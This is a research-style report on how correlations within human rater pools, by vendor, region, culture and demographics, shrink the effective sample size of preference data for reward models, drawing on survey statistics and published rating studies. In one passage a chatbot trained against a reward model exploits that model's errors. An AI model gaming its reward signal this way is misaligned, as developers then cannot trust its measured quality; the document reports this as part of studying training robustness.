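LMArena gives the clearest case of one group's preference ending up in a reward model. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate there by 31 percentage points, and that refusals often lost to toxic answers. A reward model they trained on these votes got 8.9% of the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark right, when guessing would get 25%. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest contrast between refusing and complying, safety accuracy rose to 46.2% without measurable harm on the other questions. The experiment edited only one group's labels, so it doesn't show how a reward model trained on another group's judgments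 of the same pairs would differ.

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) trained two existing reward models further on PRISM preferences, separately for each of seven countries, and tested each resulting model on other people from the same country. Average accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.1% for the OpenAssistant reward model but barely changed for the more recent Tülu 3 model, from 62.6% to 62.9%. Mexico gained 9 points with the first model and about half a point with the second.

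Part of the gain with OpenAssistant may come from training on PRISM conversations rather than from learning national taste. Testing how well a model trained on Chilean preferences predicts Mexican ones would help separate the two, but the main comparison has no such control. National taste also seems to explain only part of the disagreement. On test pairs where a country's raters had contradicted the original OpenAssistant model, the version trained on that country's data agreed with the raters only 27% of the time. The remaining disagreement may reflect individual taste or noise. Some countries also had few raters, since the cutoff for inclusion was just over 20.

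Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, found that chatbots behaved differently depending on which group's feedback they were trained on. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers on five-point scales, and trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model, and an AI judge scored the results. Across seven base models, training on feedback from liberals rather than conservatives, or from White rather than Black raters, raised scores for emotional awareness by about 5 percentage points. Training on women's rather than men's feedback lowered toxicity by about 3.5 points.

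These differences may reflect leniency rather than taste, because the raters graded answers one at a time and differences in leniency need not have cancelled out. Conservative and Black participants gave the answers higher marks for emotional awareness, and men rated them less toxic. In all three contrasts, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better, and strictness alone might explain that. Raters within the same group also disagreed considerably about toxicity, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

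Sana and colleagues avoided the leniency problem by using preference pairs. They trained one model with DPO on all 57,750 PRISM pairs, from 1,394 raters, and another on the 5,737 pairs from a panel of 145 raters whose demographics roughly matched those of US adults. An AI judge then ranked the models' answers by how well they followed 75 principles that a broadly representative group of Americans had written and voted on. The panel's model, trained on a tenth of the data, beat the full pool's model 62% of the time.

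A third model used all the pairs but weighted each rater by the chance of being drawn for such a panel. Averaged over the possible panels, the two methods have the same training objective, yet the weighted model beat the full pool's model only 52% of the time. Most of the panel's advantage therefore seems to come from something other than demographic balance. Chance in drawing the single panel could explain it, as could repeated training on a small dataset, although retraining the panel's model for fewer steps did not change the ranking. Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from the US part of the study.

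## Correlations measured in ordinary surveys

Nobody has measured ρ among the raters of preference data, but survey researchers have measured it for decades in groups that resemble rater pools in some respects. People who have the same interviewer, or live in the same neighbourhood or country, tend to give somewhat similar answers.

### Answers collected by one interviewer

An interviewer may reword a question or skip an answer category, and the same habit then affects all of their interviews. Kish studied this problem in 1962. Each interviewer's respondents form a cluster, so the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of interviews per interviewer. Schnell and Kreuter (2005), in *Separating interviewer and sampling-point effects*, give an average ρ of 0.01 for a series of studies that includes Kish's, and note that values above 0.1 are rare. Even with a ρ of 0.01, 70 interviews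 per interviewer produce a design effect of 1.69.

The evidence is mixed on whether interviewers influence answers about opinions more than answers about facts, and Kish did not find that they do. In the 1950 US census, interviewers affected answers to factual questions that required people to search their memory or do a calculation. One explanation is that people without a ready answer look to the interviewer for hints. Raters who compare two long answers on an unfamiliar topic may similarly look for hints in the vendor's guidelines and from team leaders.

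*Interviewer variance and its effects on estimates* (Loosveldt, Wuyts and Beullens, 2018) found that interviewers also affect how much people vary their answers between questions, which distorts the correlations between attitudes. Their influence varied greatly from country to country. A reward model estimates relationships rather than averages, so a vendor could distort it in a similar way.

Like an interviewer, a vendor influences how a whole group of people understands a task. An interviewer is present for every answer, though, while most raters presumably work alone at a screen, so interviewer correlations could overstate ρ for raters. They could also understate it, because an interviewer's respondents are mostly strangers who never passed the same hiring test, trained together or depended on the same employer for pay. Interviewers have some influence over who takes part (the research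 review *Explaining Interviewer Effects* (West and Blom, 2017) covers contact and recruitment), but vendors have much more. For questions of style, 0.01 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### Interviewers and neighbourhoods

In most face-to-face surveys one interviewer covers one neighbourhood. If the people there answer alike, nobody can tell whether the neighbourhood or the interviewer is responsible. An interpenetrated design solves this. Researchers list the addresses in each area, shuffle them and give each of several interviewers a random share. Two people in one area who answered different interviewers then have only the area in common, while two people who answered the same interviewer have both in common:

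Cov(same area, different interviewers) = σ²area

Cov(same area, same interviewer) = σ²area + σ²interviewer

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves the interviewers' part.

Schnell and Kreuter ran a study of this kind on fear of crime in 160 German election districts. Two survey institutes each sent one interviewer to every district. Schnell and Kreuter dropped districts with too few interviews, which left 2,280 respondents and 264 interviewers. On most questions, interviewers accounted for more of the variance in answers than districts did. On average, they accounted for 77% of the variance that interviewers and districts produced together.

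The interviewers' share of the clustering depended on the question. Home ownership varied a lot between districts, and interviewers accounted for less than 13% of its clustering. For signs of neglect such as graffiti, they accounted for about half. Their average share was 71% for factual questions and 83% for non-factual ones. Preference labels are closer to the non-factual questions, since raters usually have no record to consult on which of two answers is better.

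Schnell and Kreuter report the square roots of design effects, which averaged 1.39, so the design effect itself was about 1.9. With 8.6 respondents per interviewer, this gives a ρ of roughly 0.12. Splitting that ρ by the average shares gives about 0.09 for the interviewer and 0.03 for the district. A mail survey in the same districts, which had no interviewers, provides a check on the district figure. Its average design effect was about 1.2 with roughly seven respondents per district, which also gives a ρ of about 0.03.

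The value of 0.09 is far above the average of 0.01 in earlier studies. The subject may be part of the reason, since interviewers accounted for a larger share of the clustering on sensitive questions. The statistical model also had no separate term for the institutes, so any difference between the two institutes counted as a difference between interviewers. That difference was probably small, because the overall distributions of answers were similar even though 41% of eligible households or chosen respondents refused one institute and 30% refused the other.

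This is mildly reassuring about vendors, since two companies did the same job in the same places and got similar results. But there were only two companies, and the researchers gave them the addresses, whereas a rater vendor recruits its own raters.

The district figure of 0.03 reflects the incomes and circumstances that neighbours share, much as raters in one town might, but it leaves out any similarity that a vendor adds by selecting and training raters. An election district is much smaller than the region from which a vendor recruits, and presumably more uniform, so 0.03 is probably too high for the similarity that comes only from living in the same region.

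### People of one country

Country correlations vary widely with the question. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) calculated them for 243 World Values Survey questions answered by 87,882 people in 59 countries. The table combines some of these results with those of *Personality traits across countries* and *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others*, in which people rated others on 13 traits.

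| What people answered questions about | Average share of variance between countries |
|---|---|
| Impressions of other people | 1.4% |
| Their own personality | 1.8% |
| Science and technology | 9% |
| The economy | 13% |
| Corruption; migration | 17% each |
| Religion | 26% |
| Sexuality | 31% |

In *Whence differences in value priorities*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) used three datasets, the largest with 84,887 people in 62 countries, to study which values people consider important. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries. Conformity was the only value whose importance seemed likely to depend on a shared culture.

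The study of impressions is the closest to what raters do, because its participants judged something other than themselves. Differences between individual raters accounted for 29.1% of the variance in ratings, compared with 1.4% for differences between countries. The country differences are mostly irrelevant to preference labels, because they reflect general leniency, which cancels in a comparison.

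The country effect that remains when two targets are compared is a country's tendency to rate particular targets higher or lower than other countries do, which accounted for 0.6% of the variance. To get ρ for comparisons between two given targets, we can remove the variance that cancels (from individual raters, countries and regions) and the 10.0% from differences between targets that everyone agrees on. That leaves 58.8% of the total variance, so ρ is 0.6 / 58.8, or about 0.01.

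So for comparisons with little moral or political content, a ρ of about 0.01 between countries seems a reasonable guess. It may be much higher for prompts about religion or sex, though estimates from the World Values Survey are probably too high, because researchers often choose questions on which they expect cultures to differ. Vendors within one country should differ less in culture than countries do.

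National samples also differ from rater pools in whom they include. Palikot and colleagues note that students from different countries may resemble each other more than they resemble other people in their own countries. If vendors everywhere hire mainly graduates, the correlation within each country's pool could be low even though every pool differs from the general public in the same direction. A low ρ would therefore not rule out a bias common to all the pools.

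### An interpenetrated test for vendors

A company could measure ρ among its own raters by treating vendors as interviewers and regions as districts. It would draw a few hundred pairs of answers at random from its ordinary work and send them to every vendor with the same instructions, shuffling the order of the answers. It would need at least two vendors in each region, with several raters at each vendor judging each pair.

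Suppose the company then counts how often two raters of the same pair choose the same answer. It picks one answer in each pair at random and calls it A, so A wins half the time overall. The correlation between two raters' labels is then twice their agreement rate, minus one. The figures below are made up.

| Two raters of the same pair | Agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same vendor | 72% | 0.44 |
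| Different vendors, same region | 70% | 0.40 |
| Different regions | 69% | 0.38 |

Raters in different regions also have different vendors, so their correlation of 0.38 comes from the answers themselves, for instance because one answer is plainly wrong. The remaining 0.62 is disagreement about particular pairs, and ρ is the share of that disagreement that lies between pools. The region contributes (0.40 − 0.38) / 0.62, or about 0.03, and the vendor contributes (0.44 − 0.40) / 0.62, or about 0.06. Together they make ρ equal to (0.44 − 0.38) / 0.62, or about 0.10.

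With 200 raters per vendor, a ρ of 0.10 means a design effect of about 20, even though the agreement rates in this example differ by only three points and most people would conclude from them that the vendors are interchangeable.

If the company separates the vendor's effect from the region's, it can decide where to find additional raters. If most of the correlation comes from the vendor, a second vendor in the same city will help, perhaps at little extra cost. If most of it comes from the region, the company has to recruit in other regions.

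Schnell and Kreuter kept each interviewer in one district because sending people across Germany would have been expensive. Vendors with offices in several regions avoid that expense, so the company could compare the same vendor in different places. *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes* cites Vassallo, Durrant and Smith (2017), who simulated how well a statistical model separates interviewer effects from area effects under different patterns of assignment. The company could run similar simulations before it pays for any labels.

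The number of vendors would still limit how precisely ρ can be estimated. Groves and Magilavy (1986), in *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys*, found that estimates of ρ were unstable in surveys with 30 to 40 interviewers, and few companies could hire that many vendors. To address this, they combined estimates over many questions and nine surveys, which gave values somewhat smaller than those in the earlier literature. Averaging over hundreds of answer pairs should help in the same way if vendors disagree about different things on different pairs. It will help much less if a vendor's raters like long answers, because the same preference will appear in every pair where the lengths differ.

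Data that a company already owns will rarely meet these conditions, since vendors have usually judged different prompts. *The anchoring method* offers a partial substitute for random assignment in surveys that lack it. It accounts for differences between interviewers' respondents by using variables that the interviewer can't affect but that predict the answer, such as age and education for self-rated health. In feedback data, the length of an answer or the result of an automatic correctness check might serve as an anchor. Good anchors are hard to find, however, and these would do little to predict which of two jokes a rater finds funnier.

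### Vaccine surveys and selection

An interpenetrated test compares pools with each other, so it can't detect a difference between all the pools and the target population. Such an error can be large, as Bradley and colleagues (2021) found when they compared several surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States with official counts of vaccinated people.

*Leveraging 13 million responses to the U.S. COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey* reports that the largest survey recruited people through Facebook advertisements and had about 40,000 participants a day. That makes about 280,000 responses a week. *Causal Modeling to Mitigate Selection Bias and Unmeasured Confounding in Internet-Based Epidemiology* reports that by May 2021 the survey overestimated vaccine uptake by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey was 14 points too high, and *Reasons for COVID-19 Non-Vaccination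 from 2021 to 2023* gives its response rate at about that time as 7.4%. The Axios-Ipsos survey, with roughly 1,000 respondents in each wave, was only 5 points too high. Its organisers drew a random sample of postal addresses, and *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* explains that they gave people without internet access a tablet and a connection.

We can convert each error into an effective sample size by dividing σ² by the squared error, as we did for the vendor that recruited mostly from one half of the population. For a yes-or-no question σ² is at most 0.25, so the Facebook survey's 280,000 weekly responses were worth at most 0.25 / 0.17², or about 9 independent people. The Household Pulse estimate was worth at most 13 people and the Axios-Ipsos estimate at most 100.

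Bradley and colleagues analysed the errors with a formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng. Let n be the number of respondents, N the size of the population, and r the correlation, across the whole population, between responding to the survey and being vaccinated. Then:

Error = r × σ × √((N − n)/n)

With about 255 million American adults, a 17-point error requires an r of only about 0.011. A correlation that small would be almost impossible to notice, but the square root multiplies it by 30.

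Kish's ρ and r are different quantities. A researcher can estimate ρ from a sample with enough clusters, but r depends on the people who did not respond, so calculating it requires knowing the true answer from another source. Kish's formula also gives the typical error over many possible samples, whereas the figure of 9 people is based on the error in one actual survey, so a survey that was right by luck would get an enormous effective sample size.

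Adding clusters reduces the loss of effective sample size in Kish's formula, but the Facebook survey's error would have stayed at 17 points even if more respondents had selected themselves in the same way.

Raters select themselves too, since they have to find the work and want it. This probably biases their ratings of most features of a chatbot's answer less than it biased the vaccine estimates. People who volunteer for a health survey may well be more likely to get vaccinated, whereas there is no obvious reason why people who take up rating work should especially like bulleted lists. They might like careful, thorough answers more than most users do, but that would be difficult to check because there is no official count of how many people prefer the longer of two answers, as there was for vaccinations.

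## Studies that recorded who the raters were

Some datasets of safety ratings record each rater's country, age, gender or ethnicity. Researchers can use them to measure how much groups differ when judging AI outputs or online content, rather than when answering a general survey. Saakyan and colleagues looked for such datasets by following citations from well-known safety datasets and searching the major conferences on machine learning, language, computer vision and fairness. Among 1,062 candidate papers, they found only eight datasets that gave both the raters' demographics and a country for each rater.

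Four of the eight studies (D3, CREHate, DICES-990 and Severity) have a crossed design, in which raters from different countries judged the same items. CulturalFrames has a nested design, in which raters from each culture judged their own set of images. In PRISM, each person rated their own conversation with a chatbot, so no two people shared an item. DIVE and NLPositionality didn't balance their raters by culture, and 97% of NLPositionality's raters came from a single cultural zone.

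### The share of variance between cultural zones

Saakyan and colleagues started from a multilevel model, which gives every rater and every item its own adjustment:

Rating of item j by rater i = β₀ + u_i + v_j + e_ij

Here β₀ is the overall average, u_i is the rater's lasting tendency to give high or low ratings, v_j is the harmfulness of the item, and e_ij is whatever remains. The model treats the u's and v's as random draws from separate normal distributions. The variance of the u's is the between-rater variance.

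They then added a term for the rater's cultural zone, which raises or lowers all ratings from that zone by the same amount. The term u_i then covers only differences between people within a zone, so its variance shrinks. The percentage decrease, called the "reduction in rater variance", measures how much of the lasting difference between raters is associated with their zone. In D3, where about 4,300 people in 21 countries rated how offensive comments were, the variance fell from 0.43 to 0.41, a 5.2% drop calculated before rounding.

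The table gives the reduction for each dataset, with either demographics or cultural zones added to the basic model.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters | Demographics | Cultural zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREHate | Toxic posts | 1,039 | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | 1,303 | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 10.5% | 1.7% |
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 636 | 8.9% | 2.6% |
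| Severity | Harmful topics | 1,416 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| D3 | Offensive comments | 4,309 | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 379 | 4.4% | 18.4% |

Zones and demographics each reduced the variance by about 5% on average. They overlap little, since adding zones to a model that already contained demographics still reduced the variance by 4.64% on average. The exception is DIVE, whose raters all lived in Britain or the United States. There, adding the zone where raters were born to a model that already contained ethnicity did not reduce the variance further.

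The average for zones depends heavily on CulturalFrames, and without it the average is 3.2%. In CulturalFrames, each culture's raters saw different images, and image generators may well produce more stereotyped images of some cultures than of others, so part of the 18.4% could come from the images.

The share also depends on how the groups are drawn. CREHate's raters came from five countries, and the zones put Singapore and South Africa together. When Saakyan and colleagues instead divided countries into four quadrants by their scores on two scales of values, those two countries separated and the share rose from 0.4% to 2.3%. In CulturalFrames, the same change cut the share from 18.4% to 1.9%. Grouping raters by vendor is a third way to divide them, and it could give a larger or smaller share than either.

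Country is only a stand-in for culture, and results depend on which of a rater's countries is used. In PRISM, zones based on where people were born predicted ratings better than zones based on where they lived. Nationality may be even less reliable, because some crowdworkers with several nationalities report whichever pays best.

These percentages are shares of the between-rater variance, whereas ρ is a share of the total variance, which also includes the residual. In D3, the fitted variance between different people's ratings of the same comment is 1.54, of which 0.43 comes from lasting differences between raters and 1.11 is residual. Zones account for about 0.022 of the total, so ρ is 0.022 / 1.54, or between 0.01 and 0.02. For datasets with yes-or-no ratings, the same calculation uses the standard residual variance of a logistic model, π²/3 or about 3.29. It gives a ρ of about 0.04 for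 DICES-990, 0.08 for CulturalFrames and less than 0.001 for CREHate.

In DICES-990, the odds that a rater in India would call a given conversation unsafe were about 2.9 times the odds for a rater in the United States. This difference between countries explained only 7.6% of the variance between raters because raters within each country differed even more. A rater one standard deviation stricter than their country's average had odds about six times those of an average rater in that country.

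These figures have a bigger problem for preference data. The zone term is the same for every item, so it measures only leniency, which cancels when a rater compares two items. If a zone tends to judge particular items differently, this model leaves that tendency in the residual, and we have to look at single items to see it.

### Items that divide the groups

Saakyan and colleagues also counted the items that only one quadrant would judge unsafe. For each item, they estimated the probability H that a majority of a quadrant's people would call it unsafe, starting from a flat prior and updating on the ratings. They required at least three ratings from a quadrant, and with a few exceptions they left out quadrants whose raters all shared one gender, age group or ethnicity. The score for quadrant q is the probability that q objects and every other quadrant does not:

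S_q = H_q × (1 − H_r) × (1 − H_s) × …

An item counts as culturally sensitive if S_q exceeds 0.5. One comment in D3 expressed disgust at the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant found it harmful, and none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did. H is 0.984 for five objections out of five and 0.002 for none out of eight, so the score from these two quadrants alone is 0.984 × (1 − 0.002), or about 0.98.

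On average across six datasets, 10.5% of items passed a threshold of 0.5, 3.4% passed 0.7, and 0.4% passed 0.9. A company that recruited raters from the wrong quadrants could therefore label as safe a fair number of items that people elsewhere would find harmful.

Some of these items probably passed by chance. Suppose an item has three raters in each of two quadrants, and each rater has a 40% chance of calling it unsafe. The item would pass the 0.5 threshold 21% of the time and the 0.7 threshold 3% of the time, even though the quadrants do not differ. Most items in the larger datasets had many more raters, so chance mainly affects items on which opinion is close to evenly split. Shuffling the raters among the quadrants and repeating the count would show how much of the 10% is due to chance.

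General strictness explains another part. In D3, the quadrant with traditional and survival values was the strictest overall, and it was the only one to object to 289 of the 485 sensitive items. A strict group will push borderline items over the 50% line even if it ranks them in the same order as everyone else. Strictness can't easily explain the 126 items that only the more lenient secular, self-expressive quadrant objected to, though chance may explain some of them.

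*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives a clearer example of a large difference on one item. It analyzes ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In one, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. Seventy percent of the Black raters called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. All of them lived in the United States.

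If there were equal numbers of White and Black raters, the 34-point gap on this item would give a between-group variance of 0.17² = 0.029, out of a total of 0.249, so ρ would be about 0.12. There were only 25 White and 23 Black raters, so a 95% interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 61 points. Homan and colleagues presumably chose the example because it was striking, but the history of lynching gives an obvious reason to expect a real gap. Race by itself made no clear difference across all the conversations, but most of them had nothing to do with lynching, so a gap like this one nearly disappears in the average.

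In preference data, the average ρ could be close to zero even if rater pools disagree sharply about the few pairs of answers that concern religion or race.

### Combinations of race, gender and age

The DICES data that Homan and colleagues used contain ratings from 252 people on 1,340 conversations, with 60 to 104 raters per conversation. A conversation counted as unsafe if the rater objected to it on any of 16 to 24 detailed questions.

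Neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect, but some combinations of the two did. East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to report a conversation as unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to do so. Age mattered by itself, although the paper is inconsistent about whether older or younger raters were stricter. The combined effects of race and gender were large for particular groups, but the full model explained 60.4% of the variance with or without them. Some of these effects also rest on very few people, as the sample had 24 East Asian raters, men and women together, and 10 Indigenous raters.

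The largest differences were between phases of data collection. From the first phase to the third, White raters' estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 7% to 13%, while South Asian raters moved about 52 points towards unsafe. These shifts can't be attributed to the change in raters alone, because the third phase used 350 new conversations, and more of them were harmful by design. The third phase also recruited only in the United States, while the earlier phases had recruited in India as well, so "South Asian" probably describes rather different people in the first and third phases.

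The first two phases would make a better comparison because two groups of 96 people, with only 13 in common, rated the same 990 conversations. The balance between Indian and American raters changed between phases, so an analyst would have to compare raters within each country.

For *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) recruited 630 people, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to rate about 1,000 AI-generated images. These ratings later became the DIVE dataset. Raters scored how harmful each image was to them on a scale from 0 to 4. Women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85, while Black raters averaged 1.2 and White raters 0.77.

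They also measured how cohesive each group was by dividing the agreement among its members by the agreement between members and outsiders. A score of 1 means members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. Groups defined by a single trait scored close to 1, with a high of 1.12 for Black raters. Some groups defined by two traits scored higher: 1.15 for South Asian women, 1.29 for Black millennials and 1.38 for Black members of Generation Z.

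The formula from the interpenetrated test converts the index into a rough ρ. It divides the extra agreement within a group by the disagreement that remains between groups. Average agreement in the study was 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If agreement with outsiders was about the same, an index of 1.12 gives (0.28 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.04. The average index over the five ethnic groups was 1.04, which gives about 0.01. For Black members of Generation Z the result is 0.13, but that is the highest of many combinations, so it probably overstates the typical value.

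Combinations of traits may be a better guide to rater pools than single traits. A vendor that hires recent graduates in one city, for example, selects on age, education and place at once, so its staff could be more alike than any one of those traits would suggest.

### Individual habits and moral values

There is good evidence that demographic groups are poor predictors of an individual rater's answers. Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which individual rating behaviour or moral values predicted safety labels better than demographics did. In their own models of DICES-990, zones and demographics together left 87% of the variance between raters unexplained.

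Individual habits can also be stable. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examined four people who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each decision. One chose "neutral" most often, and another "contradiction". Their explanations also differed in recurring ways, such as length and use of quotation.

A rater's zone matters little for predicting one person's rating, but it matters much more for an average over many raters from the same zone. In D3, differences between individuals within a zone had a variance of 0.41, about 18 times the variance between zones (0.022). If 1,000 people from one zone rate the same comment, the individual differences and the residual together contribute (0.41 + 1.11) / 1,000, or about 0.0015, to the variance of the average. The zone still contributes 0.022, about 15 times as much. The two contributions are equal at roughly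 70 raters, and beyond that the zone's is larger.

Strong individual differences therefore lower ρ but don't make it zero. Moral values could even cause a pool's ρ to be high. If people with similar values tend to apply to the same vendor or pass the same hiring test, a questionnaire on values would predict individual labels well, and the vendor's average would still lean one way. Saakyan and colleagues note that collecting such values from every rater is expensive, which is one reason researchers use country and age instead.

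### From ratings to preferences

All eight datasets contain ratings of one item at a time, so groups can differ merely because they use the scale differently. Some raters use only the ends of a scale, and others cluster around a few scores. For this reason, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, developed measures of how well a group's scores track the severity of a violation. Differences in scale use may not appear in preference labels.

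In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested how closely ratings and preferences correspond. They asked 33 computer science students to judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers twice, once by rating each answer from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between them. A student's choice matched the one implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time, with "no preference" counted as a separate choice. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.55.

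Students agreed about as much in one format as in the other, but they tended to disagree about different items. The amount of disagreement on a pair in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with the amount in the other. Each item had just two raters, which makes disagreement a noisy measure and lowers that correlation. Still, the result suggests that items that divide two groups in a safety dataset may not divide them in a preference dataset. Group differences in preferences could be smaller, because a rater's leniency cancels out when comparing two responses, or larger on matters of style that safety ratings don't cover.

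### Different pools judging the same items

None of the eight datasets records which vendor supplied each rater. If a dataset's raters came from several vendors, differences between the vendors would be included in the u's and could be mistaken for the habits of individual raters.

*Whose Gold?* (2026) comes closest to comparing vendors. It studied two preference datasets labeled by both crowdworkers and experts. Excluding items that needed a tie-breaking rule, the two pools chose opposite winners on 9.2% of items in MultiPref and 8.5% in MT-Bench. Counting every change in the majority label raises these figures to 23.6% and 30.5%. Yet expert labels and crowd labels ranked the chatbots in the same order.

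These reversals need a baseline, because two panels from a single pool would also disagree sometimes. Suppose each panel has three raters, and each rater has a 75% chance of choosing the more popular answer. Two panels from the same pool would then choose opposite winners 26% of the time. A reversal rate of 9% therefore doesn't by itself show that crowdworkers and experts have different tastes. Splitting each pool in half and counting the reversals between the halves would give this baseline.

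*Whose Gold?* also reports that three AI judges each agreed more often with the crowd's majority than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This suggests that the difference between the two pools isn't all noise, since the judges should have agreed with both about equally if the reversals were purely random and both pools were equally consistent. But the gap could also arise if the experts disagreed more among themselves than the crowd did.

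The unchanged ranking is reassuring for anyone who only wants to know which chatbot is better. It is less reassuring for anyone training a reward model, which learns from the label on each pair. Random reversals would only add noise, but reversals concentrated in pairs where one answer is longer or more technical would suggest a preference specific to one rater pool.

Training and instructions may make rater pools differ more than background does. Rastogi and colleagues also had about five experts, trained on specific safety policies, rate each image. For about a quarter of the images, most of the experts chose "safe" and the diverse raters chose "unsafe". The two groups disagreed most about bias and stereotypes. But in the earlier DICES conversations, the experts leaned more towards "unsafe" than the diverse raters did. Some of the gap on images comes from the method, because the two groups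 used different scales and the diverse raters' labels were the higher of two scores, one for harm to themselves and one for harm to others.

Task difficulty also seems to matter. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared experts, students, crowdworkers and a language model on two labelling tasks. On the simpler task, category frequencies differed slightly but systematically by annotator type. On the more complex one, students and crowdworkers produced noticeably fewer labels in every category.

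Participants can differ greatly between recruitment platforms even when the screening is the same. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two sites where researchers recruit paid participants. Both groups had to live in the United States and have an approval rate above 98%. Automated checks flagged 4 of the 50 people on Prolific and 41 of the 49 on Mechanical Turk for using a language model to answer. Twenty people on Mechanical Turk and none on Prolific had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that they were working together.

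The survey did not collect preference labels, and the samples were small, but a gap of 8% against 84% is too large to be due to chance. Raters who hand their work to the same language model would resemble each other much more than people of the same age or country. Zhang and Martinez found values of ρ of at least 0.50 among repeated verdicts from one model, compared with the 0.01 to 0.08 that cultural zones produce in most of these ratings. A company could buy labels from vendors in different countries and still get much the same opinion from all of them if their staff used the same chatbot.

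## What is known about the rater pools that AI companies use

AI companies described their raters in most detail in 2022, when a few dozen people could supply most of a chatbot's preference labels. The workforces are now far larger, and the companies publish much less about them.

### Rater groups in 2022

OpenAI sent its InstructGPT contractors a voluntary survey, and 19 of the roughly 40 replied. The nationality percentages reported by Ouyang and colleagues are consistent with 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. The respondents were more alike in age and education, with nearly three quarters under 35 and 17 of the 19 holding a university degree.

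OpenAI wanted contractors who would notice content that offends different groups. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the company could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. The researchers answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room, so one answer could influence everyone's labels.

Anthropic recruited mostly in the United States for its early data on helpfulness and harmlessness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes inviting experienced American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and hiring others through Upwork. Anthropic had also tried workers from other countries, whose data looked worse in spot checks, but it did not study this systematically. Raters chatted with a model that offered two replies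 at each turn, and they chose the more helpful one, or the more harmful one if their task was to provoke bad behavior.

When Anthropic reviewed these raters, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic judged the raters mainly on their writing, and it built up a group of around 30 "select" workers, half of them from Mechanical Turk. These roughly 15 people usually supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a week. A larger group of general workers mainly tried to provoke harmful answers. The table compares the people who answered each company's survey.

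| | InstructGPT contractors | Anthropic's select workers | Anthropic's general workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| University degree | 89% | 71% | 64% |

Uneven workloads make a workforce statistically smaller than its headcount. In the formula for pools, raters and labels, R equally busy raters contribute σ²rater/R to the variance of a mean. If each rater i supplies a share p_i of the labels, that term becomes σ²rater × Σp_i², so the workforce is equivalent to 1/Σp_i² equally busy raters. When 20 people supply 80% of the labels, their average share is 4%, so Σp_i² is at least 20 × 0.04² = 0.032. The workforce is then equivalent to at most 31 equally busy raters, even if thousands of other people supply the remaining 20%.

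*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), another Anthropic paper, describes 324 American workers who tried to provoke harmful answers. About 50 of them wrote about 80% of the attacks, so by the same formula the group is equivalent to at most about 77 people who each wrote the same number of attacks.

Neither figure accounts for what the raters had in common, and Anthropic's select workers shared a lot. Staff talked to them daily on Slack and discussed difficult cases with the whole group. Anthropic later released the comparisons as HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues found that the preferences in this dataset showed a dislike of the flippant jokes that Reddit users favored. A few dozen people, most of them American, could be responsible for that dislike.

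Bai and colleagues tested the robustness of their reward models by splitting the data in half, training a reward model on each half, then training a chatbot against the first model and scoring it with the second. The two models' scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples and then diverged, a sign that the chatbot had begun to exploit errors specific to the first model. But like OpenAI's test on left-out raters, this test could not detect a preference shared by the whole workforce.

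In *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on one of Google's early chatbots, the company's researchers acknowledged that their raters might not reflect the chatbot's users, because too many of the raters were aged 25 to 34. The group that rated safety had 116 members.

### The vendors of 2025 and 2026

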